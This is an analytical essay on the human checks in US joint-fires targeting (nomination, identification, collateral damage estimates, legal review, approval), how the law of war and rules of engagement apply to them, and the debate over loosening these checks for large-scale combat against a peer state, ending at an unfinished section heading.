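# Human checks on joint fires in a war between peers: how rules of engagement and approval procedures change with the intensity of the fighting

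## The human checks between finding a target and firing

Joint fires are coordinated attacks that use weapons (artillery, aircraft, ships, missiles) from two or more armed services for a single purpose. Before most such attacks, some people establish what the target is, others estimate how many civilians the weapon might hurt, a lawyer gives advice, and a commander of a specified rank approves or rejects the strike. A human check is any point in this sequence where a person can stop, change or approve the strike.

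For much of the past two decades, the United States and its allies ran these checks in counterinsurgency, fighting armed groups that live among civilians. They usually controlled the air and had time to deliberate. In a peer conflict, a war against a state whose forces are roughly equal in reach and technology, the same staffs would face far more targets and have far less time for each. The US term for high-intensity war between large conventional forces is large-scale combat operations. Whether a commander can safely drop a check depends on which mistake it prevents.

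### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The US manual on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic. In deliberate targeting, staffs plan attacks on targets they know about in advance. They either schedule the attack or hold it ready until the target appears. In dynamic targeting, they act on targets found too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The two differ in timing, so planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, and a building discovered this morning may need the dynamic process even though it is fixed. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

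Both kinds of targeting follow a six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives; staffs develop and rank targets; specialists match weapons to them; the commander approves a prioritised list and planners assign forces; units plan and carry out their missions; and analysts assess the results, which inform the next cycle. In Fires (2018), a US artillery bulletin, Major General Joseph Martin and Colonel Rory Crooks describe an army division's part in this cycle. Its targeting staff meets for 90 minutes to work through the next four days. The general gives guidance for the fourth day, and the staff recommends which aircraft and sensors to request for the third, checks what it received for the second, and makes final changes for the first.

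Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something (find). Operators confirm what it is and exactly where it is (fix), then keep it in view (track). In the "target" step, the staff checks the rules, picks a weapon, estimates the harm, clears the area and obtains a decision. The crew then fires (engage), and someone checks the result (assess). If operators lose track of the target, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Planned targets go through the same steps on the day of the strike, mostly to confirm earlier decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in both kinds of targeting but accept that a dynamic target may have a less complete file.

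### Ten checks and the errors they should catch

Public doctrine gives few durations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as having no fixed timeline, and the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The last column below therefore gives only orders of magnitude, inferred from where each check falls in the cycle.

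| Check | Who does it | Error it should catch | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Targeting staff and analysts of the land, air or sea component | Attacking something that does not serve the campaign | Days; minutes for an unexpected target |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Intelligence agencies outside the command | A wrong account of what the target is or who else uses it | Days, where the commander asks for it |
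| Validation | A board, or operations staff in a dynamic strike | A target outside the commander's guidance, the law of war or the rules of engagement | Days ahead; minutes when repeated |
| Positive identification | Sensor operators, analysts, sometimes the crew | Hitting the wrong person or object | Seconds to hours of watching |
| Collateral damage estimate | Certified staff | Unforeseen harm to civilians nearby | Minutes to hours |
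| Legal advice | A judge advocate (military lawyer) | A misreading of the law or the rules | Alongside the other checks |
| Approval | The commander who holds target engagement authority, the power to approve a strike | A strike that is not worth its risks | Minutes; longer if it goes up a level |
| Clearance | Airspace and fire-support staff, liaison officers | Hitting friendly aircraft or troops | Minutes, or settled a day or more ahead |
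| The firing crew | Pilot, drone crew, gun or launcher crew | A scene that has changed since approval | Seconds to minutes |
| Assessment | Analysts and sensor operators | A miss taken for a hit, a needless second strike, harm nobody recorded | Minutes to weeks |

Staffs run several checks at once and repeat others, so the order is looser than a table suggests. Organisations also place the same check at different points in the cycle. *AFI14-417* (2026), a U.S. Air Force instruction for its units, includes the collateral damage estimate in target development, whereas the Joint Chiefs put it one phase later. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), holds that positive identification belongs to the fix step only in dynamic targeting.

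### One counterinsurgency strike, from nomination to assessment

The steps in the following example come from the Joint Chiefs' doctrine. The strike itself, including the people, place and timings, is invented to illustrate them.

An analyst in a task force might believe that a man who builds roadside bombs sleeps in a compound at the edge of a town. When she nominates him as a target, her file must show both that he is an insurgent and that removing him would help achieve something the commander wants, in this case fewer bombs on one supply road.

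The commander asks an outside intelligence agency to vet the file, because only a single phone links the bomb-maker to the compound. An analyst there asks whether the phone still belongs to him, and the task force spends a week finding out. Vetting is optional, and the commander may still strike if the agency objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets with a high risk of mistaken characterisation or possible civilian use. They advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and take attention away from the difficult cases.

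Next, a validation board checks the file against the commander's guidance, the law of war (the binding international rules on whom and what forces may attack) and the rules of engagement (the state's own orders to its forces on using force). The officer who chairs the board accepts the target on the condition that forces do not strike while the neighbours' children are in the yard. That puts the bomb-maker on the restricted list, which holds valid targets with limits on how forces may attack them. A mosque down the road is on the no-strike list, which contains protected places rather than targets.

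Eleven days later a drone spots the man's car. The drone's sensor operator and a video analyst spend three hours on positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful target. They compare the driver, the car and his routine with the file, and they can take this long because nobody is shooting at the drone.

Meanwhile, a certified analyst estimates what a small missile would do to the compound and the houses around it. Her estimate doesn't exceed the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority, so the decision stays with the task force. The most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that no commander should decide on the number alone. The task force's lawyer reads the estimate alongside the board's condition and asks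 who is in the yard now. Nobody is there, and the commander approves the strike.

An airspace controller keeps a helicopter out of the missile's path, and a liaison officer confirms that no friendly patrol is near the wall. The drone's pilot now has permission to fire. Two children come out of the gate, so he waits until they have gone before firing. The drone stays overhead while another analyst judges whether the missile hit the right man and whether anyone else is hurt.

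Eleven people could have stopped this strike before the missile left the drone: the nominating analyst, the agency's analyst, the board's chair, the video analyst, the sensor operator, the damage analyst, the lawyer, the commander, the airspace controller, the liaison officer and the pilot. The chair, the commander, the controller, the liaison officer and the pilot can halt it by withholding a decision, a clearance or the shot itself. The other six supply a judgement, which stops the strike only if somebody acts on it. The analyst who assesses the result can prevent only a second missile.

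How much protection the eleven checks give depends on the kind of mistake. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), written for the US research organisation CNA, drew on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the past two decades. About half came from misidentification. In some of those cases people misread behaviour, appearance or an electronic signature. In others they had correct information about a real threat but attached it to the wrong place, which is the error the agency's question about the phone was meant to catch. The rest was collateral damage near a valid target. Sometimes nobody noticed that civilians were present, or civilians arrived after the estimate, or the weapon had a greater effect than the staff expected. In other cases the commander had foreseen and accepted the harm, and the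 only relevant check there is the approval itself.

Lewis and colleagues also found that in many incidents somebody knew a fact that would have stopped the attack if it had reached the others. Another reason a long chain of checks can fail is that its members rely on the same source. In the invented strike, the video analyst, the sensor operator and the pilot all watch the same camera, so a picture that misleads one of them will probably mislead all three. A fourth person watching that camera would add little protection.

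### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation usually classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system attacks by itself once activated, and no person can intervene in time. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons has three roughly parallel categories, which Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, lists as semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous.

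The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and the same weapon can be classified in two ways. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on such weapons, treats the difference between on and out of the loop as one of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but the gun picks and engages targets faster than anyone could follow, and the entry classes it as out of the loop. The entry Classes a self-aiming rifle as on the loop, although the rifle will not fire until a human has selected the target, which puts a human in the loop by the definitions above.

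The larger problem with the phrase "a human in the loop" is that it doesn't specify how many people are involved, at which step they act, how long they have, or whether they see anything beyond the machine's own output. It covers the bomb-maker strike, which involved eleven people over several weeks. It also covers a strike by one aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that such an aircraft may complete every step from find to assess, with much shorter coordination and approval, so a single pilot could do in minutes what took the task force weeks. The phrase even covers an operator who has ten seconds to accept or reject a target that software proposes, even if nobody has vetted the intelligence or estimated the harm.

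### What "intensity" bundles together

The intensity of fighting has at least six components: the number of targets, how fast they move, the threat to one's own force, the state of communications, the density of civilians, and what is at stake. Officers and lawyers often treat intensity as a single quantity when they say that checks must change with it, but its components do not rise together, and each strains different checks. A naval battle in mid-ocean may have many fast targets and hardly any civilians, while a siege may have slow targets in streets full of civilians.

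The more targets a staff has, the less time it has to nominate, vet, validate and approve each one. In a stability operation, it can build a folder on one man and keep several sensors over his neighbourhood. Against a near-peer enemy, Martin and Crooks write in Fires, the targets are formations. Their worked example has three priority formations for one day. At that rate, a 90-minute meeting that covers four days has seven and a half minutes for each formation. One of the three is an artillery brigade with 18 rocket launchers, which the staff wants to cut to three. That leaves about half a minute per launcher to settle who finds it, who hits it, who confirms the hit and how the airspace stays clear. People still make the decisions in this meeting, which has more than twenty seats, including one for a lawyer, but the decisions are about whole brigades.

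Time pressure falls on the later checks, which are identification, the damage estimate and the approval. If the target is a launcher that drives off after firing, every check has to be finished before it leaves. Clearance is least affected because a staff can do it early. The division in Fires, for example, reserves blocks of airspace in advance so that nobody has to clear them during the engagement.

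Forces have less time to watch a target when they are in danger themselves. The three-hour watch over the bomb-maker's car depended on aircraft being able to stay overhead safely. Martin and Crooks want reconnaissance aircraft to stay only long enough to identify the target, guide the fires and check the damage, since an aircraft that lingers is more likely to be destroyed or jammed. That leaves less time for positive identification before the strike and for assessment after it. Lewis and colleagues report that incidents of civilian harm and friendly fire in high-intensity fighting look much like those in low-intensity fighting. The need for identification therefore stays roughly the same, despite the shorter time available.

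Jamming removes the checks that depend on a radio link to someone far away. Units first lose vetting by a distant agency, approval by a senior headquarters and advice from that headquarters' lawyers. The crew can still make its own check, which may be the only one left. The U.S. Air Force expects that adversaries will be able to cut or degrade its communications, and it wants airmen at every level to be ready to make decisions when they can't reach their superiors.

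Civilian density has the opposite effect, because more people near the target make the estimate of civilian harm harder and more important. They also make it more likely that someone will walk into view after approval. The estimate may be quick and the answer obvious for a tank column in empty desert, but the same column parked between apartment blocks needs more scrutiny than most counterinsurgency targets did. The staff also has the least time for that scrutiny in a war between peers.

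How much risk a commander will accept in exchange for speed depends on the stakes. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a commander in a major campaign may accept more danger to civilians and friendly forces to strike an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the risk of collateral damage may call for slower and more detailed coordination. High stakes can also lengthen the approval chain, because a strike with serious political consequences may have to go up to national leaders however fast the battle is moving.

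## What the law of war requires and what rules of engagement add

A commander who wants to drop a check needs to know whether the law of war requires it or his own government added it in the rules of engagement. The government can change those rules overnight, but the law of war still binds its forces, however badly the fighting goes.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the written law on attacking targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military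 action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that carries only farm traffic becomes a military objective when an enemy armoured division is about to cross it.

An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and the rule sets no ratio between them. Ten expected civilian deaths may be lawful in an attack on an army headquarters, while even one may be excessive in an attack on a single supply truck.

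Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to obey the other two rules. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo counts seven components in it (IIHL, 2021). An attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. The attacker must refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive harm, cancel or suspend one that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

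The United States never joined the Protocol. It follows the parts that it accepts as customary law, which binds states because they generally act on it and regard it as law. An Army legal handbook, quoted in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* by the Harvard law professor Naz Modirzadeh, states that no authoritative list of those parts exists. A 1986 US memorandum named several: the ban on attacking civilians, the protection of civilian objects and the definition of a military objective (apart from a reference to reprisals). From Article 57 it named constant care, warnings, and reasonable precautions at sea and in the air. It omitted proportionality and the duty to verify. Modirzadeh reports, however, that since at least the 1990s the United States has assumed that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind it, though she treats the exact reach of some of these provisions as unsettled.

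The US definition of a military objective is also wider than that of many allies. It includes "war-sustaining" objects, such as those that earn money for the enemy, and the Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the Taliban's opium business as an example. In *Challenging Common Assumptions About Civilian Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2026), on West Point's Articles of War blog, Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, asks what this view would mean against an enemy state, whose finances depend on the work and taxes of millions of civilians. The more checks a staff drops in a peer war, the more depends on the definition, because even a perfectly executed strike kills the wrong people if it hits a kind of object that should not be a target.

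### Why the duty depends on time and information

The core rules are the same in counterinsurgency and in peer conflict. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes this body of law, describes the rules on conducting hostilities as customary law both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. If a peer war calls for fewer checks, the reason has to be the circumstances of the fighting, most of which matter legally because they affect which precautions are "feasible".

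The Protocol does not define "feasible". Later treaty rules on mines and incendiary weapons, which bind the United States, define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Suppose a radar detects a rocket launcher at the edge of a village. If a drone is free and the launcher will stay for an hour, the commander can use the drone to check the target, so the law requires him to do so. If the launcher will drive off in four minutes and jamming has cut the link to the drone, he may have only the radar track and yesterday's map of the village. He may lawfully rely on those if they give him enough reason to believe that the target is a launcher and that the harm will not be excessive.

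Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. The Manual, which Modirzadeh quotes, calls this standard the "Rendulic Rule", after Lothar Rendulic, the German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

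When time is short, the law demands less checking, but attackers still may not attack on a guess. The duties to verify targets and take precautions are limited to what is "feasible", but the bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm have no such limit. The Manual requires a good-faith judgement based on available information and excludes "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", as Duke University's *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) explains. The law does not set one percentage of certainty for every attack, and *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues that a fixed threshold does not match how forces choose targets in practice.

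No article prescribes a number of checks either. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" without saying how many people must be involved. A pilot acting alone can satisfy it by identifying the target, weighing the likely harm and choosing a suitable weapon, while the eleven people in the bomb-maker strike could have breached it if none of them had asked who was in the yard.

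### Standing rules, supplemental rules and self-defence

Rules of engagement turn the law, the government's policy and the commander's plan into orders. In a 2020 speech, Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, compared the law to a doorway and the narrower rules of engagement to the eye of a needle. The speech appears in Duke University's *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT “hangover”; ROE, war-sustaining targets, and much more!*.

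US forces have standing rules that apply at all times and centre on self-defence. A unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Supplemental rules, written for a particular operation, might authorise a type of target, reserve a weapon for a general's approval or forbid fire across a border. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, note that the standing rules also give commanders a familiar procedure for requesting the delegation of authority to lower levels.

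Once a government declares an enemy force hostile, status-based targeting allows its troops to attack people or objects because they belong to that force, whatever they are doing at the time. As Pede explains in *Mind the Gap* (Articles of War, 2024), after positive identification a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is eating, sleeping or digging a trench, armed or not, unless he is surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or capture. Conduct-based targeting permits an attack only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. It takes longer because somebody has to watch and interpret a person's actions as well as establish who he is.

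US forces applied the conduct-based rule in Iraq and Afghanistan because they were killing civilians whom they had mistaken for fighters. In *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?*, Muhammedally (2021) gives the examples of people at checkpoints, farmers digging irrigation ditches and families in their homes during raids. Muhammedally, who works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that trains armed forces to reduce civilian harm, says humanitarian organisations do not ask soldiers to wait for hostile intent before firing on an enemy armoured column, so long as somebody assesses proportionality. She and Pede therefore largely agree about uniformed troops and tanks. An unmarked pickup truck behind the front is a harder case because it could belong to a supply unit or a farmer. Status-based targeting lets soldiers fire regardless of what an enemy driver is doing, but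 they must still determine whether the driver is a member of the enemy's forces.

### Approval levels and the casualty cut-off value

Rules of engagement also assign approval to particular ranks, depending on the weapon, the place, the kind of target or the expected harm. The casualty cut-off value is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander may approve a strike without referring it to a higher headquarters. If the value is five, the commander must refer any strike that the staff expects to kill six or more civilians. If it is zero, the commander must refer any strike expected to kill even one.

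The cut-off value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is legal. With a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill three falls below it, but those deaths may be excessive if the only gain is one empty truck. A strike expected to kill eight may be lawful, even though it is above the cut-off, if the target is the headquarters directing an offensive. Raising the cut-off therefore lets an officer decide on more strikes without a second opinion, but the officer's legal duty stays the same.

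Army lawyers in Europe recommended such a rise after exercises for high-intensity war. Two of them, whom Modirzadeh quotes, wanted a high cut-off value and permission to exceed it at the lowest possible level. They feared that repeatedly sending decisions upward could be catastrophic for US formations at the start of an offensive. In an article she also quotes, Lieutenant General Beagle and his co-authors go further. They expect the rules of engagement for large-scale combat to contain no such numbers, because a commander may know only the size of the building, which would make a cut-off based on a precise estimate useless. The commander would still have to judge proportionality, but with less information and no one above him to question his judgement.

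### Which checks carry out a legal duty

Most of the ten checks in the targeting process combine a legal duty with a procedure added by policy. The table separates the two.

| Check | Legal duty behind it | What policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The target must be a military objective (Article 52) | The file and the link to the campaign plan |
| Vetting | Feasible verification (57) | Review by an outside agency |
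| Validation | Refraining from unlawful attacks (57) | The board, the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement |
| Positive identification | Distinction (48) and feasible verification (57) | Required sensors or sources, long periods of watching |
| Collateral damage estimate | A forecast of harm for the proportionality test (51, 57) | Certified analysts, a set method, the cut-off value |
| Legal advice | Advisers available to commanders when necessary (82, for parties to the Protocol) | A lawyer present for each strike |
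| Approval | Somebody must weigh harm against advantage (51, 57) | That person's rank |
| Clearance | None, so far as it protects only friendly forces | Nearly all of it |
| Firing crew | Cancelling or suspending an unlawful attack (57) | Extra reasons to hold fire |
| Assessment | No general duty in Article 57 to count the dead after each strike | Damage assessments, civilian-harm reviews, public reports |

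Procedures for legal advice can go well beyond what the law requires. Since Vietnam, lawyers have become an essential presence when commanders decide on targets. In Articles of War's *Multi-Domain Operations* (2024), Colonel Ryan Dowdy, who headed the national security law division in the Army's top legal office, regards this as a best practice that the law does not require. He expects that commanders will often have to manage without it, because large command posts give off electronic signals that attract missiles, so staffs will have to scatter. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only legal adviser in an army corps's operations centre for three weeks. She was alone because of a shortage of senior lawyers, without any change in how the law was interpreted.

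Whether a check is required by law or only by policy also depends on circumstances. A staff may have a drone, a trained analyst or a map of hospitals only because policy called for them. Once it has them and has time to use them, using them may be a feasible precaution and therefore a legal duty. Cooper, a practitioner quoted by Modirzadeh, is sympathetic to looser rules but accepts that the law can require such steps when they are feasible. A commander therefore cannot drop a check merely because it began as policy, and has to ask whether the staff could still carry it out.

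In a speech at Duke University, Pede rejected the idea that a force must use a precision weapon whenever it has one. Modirzadeh cites another reading of Article 57, under which a force must use the most precise weapon available if the attack may cause collateral damage. Much of the disagreement is about what "available" means. A commander with forty guided missiles and a month of fighting ahead may have good military reasons to save them, whereas one with a full depot and a target beside a school would struggle to justify firing an unguided rocket.

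### The case against counterinsurgency habits

The Army had already identified seventeen gaps in its ability to fight conventional wars. In 2021 Pede and Colonel Pete Hayden argued that there was also a legal one, which they called the eighteenth capability gap. They used "legal maneuver space" to mean the room that the law leaves a commander to use force. In their view, counterinsurgency had taught officers to behave as if that room were much smaller than it is. In a passage quoted in Lattimer's Articles of War post, they called this habit, along with the belief that the law requires precision warfare, "one of the greatest dangers to our future success".

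The argument depends first on the claim that commanders hesitate to fire when the law would let them. Pede's best example, in Articles of War, is a 2020 conversation with six senior infantry commanders who had just finished a large training battle. They had not fired back when mortars and artillery in an enemy-held city fired on their troops. They explained that they were in a posture of self-defence. They believed they had authority to return fire, but had checked with higher headquarters anyway. An Army publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service, likewise predicts that senior leaders will fall back on the detailed rules they grew up with.

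These accounts make the habit believable, but Pede offers only anecdotes and does not measure how common it is. His example also suggests that better training would have helped the six commanders more than looser rules, since they already had the authority and knew it. Part of their pause may have been necessary, because somebody had to consider whether civilians remained in the city.

Pede and Hayden also hold that such hesitation will lead to deaths in a peer war. In his 2020 speech, Pede described an attack in the Donbas region of Ukraine in 2014. A drone hovered over two Ukrainian mechanised battalions for 30 seconds before Russian artillery opened fire. The Ukrainian commanders hesitated to fire back, and within three minutes the battalions were out of action, with 23 dead and 93 wounded. The case shows how little time a unit may have. It is much weaker evidence about civilian-protection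 checks, because the commanders hesitated over a warning not to provoke Russia. That warning was a political limit on escalation, which would remain even if an army abolished every damage estimate. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian return fire would have stopped a barrage that lasted only three minutes.

The remaining premise is that the habits come from policy, so commanders can drop them without giving up any legal protection. Pede calls rules of engagement indispensable and expects to have them in a war between states. He objects to a commander who sees a column of tanks and asks who can release the bomb, or who needs a 26-page directive that limits expected civilian deaths to zero. The premise is sound for the length of the directive and the rank of the approver. It is weaker for verification and damage estimates, because the policy procedure may be the only practical way for a staff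 to meet the legal duty.

### Modirzadeh's objection: the legal floor becomes the ceiling

Modirzadeh's critique, published in December 2025, centres on this last weakness. She uses the term "LSCO lawyering" for a movement among US military lawyers to define how the law applies in large-scale combat operations. She bases her account on doctrine, planning documents, and conversations with current and former legal advisers. Modirzadeh accepts that much of what these lawyers say about the law is familiar American doctrine. Commanders have long been judged by what they knew at the time, and proportionality has never been a formula. She objects that these lawyers treat the legal minimum as all that anyone may ask of a commander.

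She follows this through the three core rules. On distinction, the lawyers keep the ban on attacking civilians but want junior commanders to decide, with less information, whether something is a target. They also accept the duty to take precautions but call many of the practices used to fulfil it unworkable, because review by a team that challenges the plan slows the decision, warnings lose the element of surprise, and central legal review takes time. One group she quotes wants to replace the old "bias for restraint" with a "bias for action".

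Her objection has the most legal force on proportionality. She finds that the lawyers count national survival as part of the military advantage expected from an attack. Under Article 51, the relevant advantage is the concrete and direct one expected from the attack itself. If national survival counted in full for each strike, almost no number of civilian deaths could be excessive, and the rule would have no effect in the wars where commanders are under the most pressure to break it. A strike that would save a division may justify more civilian harm than one that destroys a truck, but only because the strike itself achieves more.

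Some of her evidence applies more narrowly than she suggests. She quotes two writers who want leaders to rely less on balancing necessity against humanity, which they find too vague for battle. But their proposal concerns split-second decisions in direct ground combat. They think the traditional balance is better suited to artillery and air power, which make up most joint fires.

Military lawyers from the United States and close allies told her, in effect, that she was overreacting. They see a modest return to distinguishing law from policy, and some pointed out that she herself had warned against confusing the two in the Obama years. Others told her that every generation of military lawyers has this argument. She replies that the change is institutional, because the ideas are now entering doctrine, legal education and command training. Her reply is reasonable, but her sources show what lawyers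 want to teach and not yet how units behave after learning it.

A stronger objection is that treaties, courts and allies have fixed the law too firmly for a group of American lawyers to change it. Modirzadeh answers that targeting law depends heavily on context, so its practical meaning can change while the text stays the same. Article 57 supports her, because it requires commanders to verify targets only as far as is feasible. If they come to regard verification by a second sensor as infeasible, they will stop doing it without any change to the treaty.

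She also argues that even if a war with China never comes, the arguments shape training and operations now. Lattimer, in Articles of War, adds the most practical reason for concern. The United States has continued to fight armed groups in Yemen and Somalia, and has attacked the much weaker states of Venezuela and Iran. If officers apply the looser standards of a peer war to such operations, civilians will lose protection even though the staff has the time and aircraft to check targets.

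Modirzadeh's critics argue that, with a Pentagon leadership hostile to legal limits, lawyers who defend a minimal version of the law may be all that keeps commanders from fighting without any law. She replies that this makes debate about the lawyers' project more urgent. Some of the lawyers share part of her worry. In Articles of War, Dowdy reports that some leaders are now "overcorrecting" and confusing less restrictive policy with the proper application of the law.

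### Whether larger wars endanger more civilians

Advocates of civilian protection reply to Pede and Hayden that a big war increases military necessity but also puts more people at risk, particularly where armies fight in cities. Muhammedally cites data showing that civilians make up 90 per cent of casualties when forces use explosive weapons in populated areas. She criticises combat training that assumes civilians will have left before the battle. She also cites an assessment of Afghanistan by Chris Kolenda, a former US Army colonel, and others, who had "high confidence" that NATO's reforms to reduce civilian harm did not weaken the protection of its own troops. The finding is evidence against the claim that restraint always leads to more soldiers' deaths, although it comes from a war in which NATO controlled the air.

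Lewis and colleagues argue that forces can reduce civilian harm without using less force. Misidentification caused much of the harm in their cases, and it also hurts the attacker militarily, because a shot at the wrong vehicle leaves the right one free to fire. They accept that procedures must change with the scale of the fighting. In a large war, commands could not examine each incident, so they would probably assess harm across whole operations.

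Pede believes that restraint can itself lead to more civilian deaths. In the 2020 speech, he cited the battle of Mosul, where coalition-backed Iraqi forces fought the Islamic State. He argued that fighting house to house with only precision or direct-fire weapons brings down every building, prolongs the battle and kills more soldiers and residents. Muhammedally, who was in Iraq during the campaign, argues by contrast that deaths and destruction rose as the campaign moved from attrition to annihilation. Neither compares similar districts taken by different methods, so their accounts don't show which approach would have spared more people.

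Lattimer questions the assumption that both camps share, arguing in Articles of War that harm depends more on how close the fighting is to civilians than on its scale. The UN monitoring mission puts civilian deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine at about 15,000, which Lattimer contrasts with higher tolls in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the 1,000-kilometre front runs through thinly populated country. In 2022 Ukrainian forces retook Kherson largely by cutting Russian supply lines, which let them fight away from the city's residents.

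The comparison is rough because the UN figure covers only deaths that its monitors could verify, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lasted much longer and included many killings by insurgents. Lattimer's main point still holds, and it changes which check matters most. The duty of constant care applies to operations as a whole, so a general who chooses to fight outside a city may protect more people than an analyst who checks each strike inside it. Damage estimates do not protect civilians whom a government has decided to target, and Lattimer also notes that such deliberate killing caused most civilian deaths in the Second World War.

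### The 2023 Law of War Manual

US legal policy moved towards more protection for civilians before moving away from it. Additional Protocol I requires that, in case of doubt, a person be considered a civilian and an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, be presumed not to serve the military. Until 2023 the Pentagon held in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no such presumption. It reversed that position on 31 July 2023, as its general counsel announced in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Commanders must now presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section of the manual covers feasible precautions for verifying military objectives.

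The Duke University critique calls the change dangerous. It gives the example of a young sergeant who enters a town and presumes that the crowd is civilian although she senses an ambush, and it asks whether she may even point her rifle. It also cites a Pentagon report on the 1991 Gulf War, which objected that a presumption moves the burden of proof from the defender, who knows how a building is used, to the attacker, who does not. Sean Watts and Hitoshi Nasu criticize the change on legal and practical grounds in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023).

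The sergeant's example is a poor test because the revised section covers planning and conducting attacks, and staying alert, taking cover and watching a crowd are not attacks. The old text also required a good-faith judgement based on facts before anyone fired, so under either version a unit with no information about a building had no lawful basis for striking it. The presumption matters more when the information is thin and mixed, because it gives the commander a starting point. The revised Manual adds that the law does not stop commanders from acting on the information they have "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, considers the legal changes significant but their implementation confusing.

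### The civilian-harm policy and its decline

The department's civilian-harm policy grew out of a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the operators believed that an aid worker's car carried explosives. Staff had confirmed the target and watched it for a long time, but Modirzadeh notes that these safeguards failed. Because the safeguards existed, journalists and members of Congress could ask why they had failed. The department ordered an inquiry and later issued an action plan that included measures against cognitive bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit expectations.

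In December 2023 the US Department of Defense turned its work on reducing civilian harm into a standing order, the Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. The Instruction standardised procedures across the services and brought civilian-harm specialists onto military staffs. The department described it as scalable, meaning that commanders could use less of it when the fighting left no time. In Articles of War, Pede welcomed its aims but insisted that it was policy, not new law. He feared that new advisers with their own reporting lines would make commanders feel watched and bring back the habit of asking permission. He gave the example of a peer enemy attacking a US position from the edge of a town. To survive, the troops would have to fire into the buildings after only a brief proportionality judgement.

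The Instruction was policy, so a new administration could withdraw support from it without changing the law. Pete Hegseth became Secretary of Defense in January 2025. Modirzadeh records that Pentagon leaders then decided to gut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was central to the effort, and that Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force without explanation. In his 2024 book, Hegseth had already dismissed modern rules of engagement as concessions to world opinion and written that "America should fight by its own rules". In a speech to senior officers at Quantico in September 2025, he said that US forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

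Pede wants officers to know the law well enough to use all the room it gives them. In his book, Hegseth asks how anyone can write universal rules about killing in war. Modirzadeh finds that few military lawyers share his position. The US withdrawal from work on civilian harm has continued abroad. According to Lattimer's Articles of War post, in January 2026 the United States missed a meeting of the international contact group on civilian harm for the first time, and campaigners have turned to the British and Dutch governments with proposals for protecting civilians in large-scale war.

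## How commanders cut checks as fighting intensifies

A defence secretary can loosen the rules of engagement for every operation at once, but in the middle of a battle, commanders usually cut checks through smaller orders. For example, a general might let colonels approve some strikes he would otherwise approve himself, or tell his staff to stop estimating the damage from strikes on farmland. Commanders are more tempted to give such orders when targets arrive faster than people can review them.

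### Sixty targets an hour

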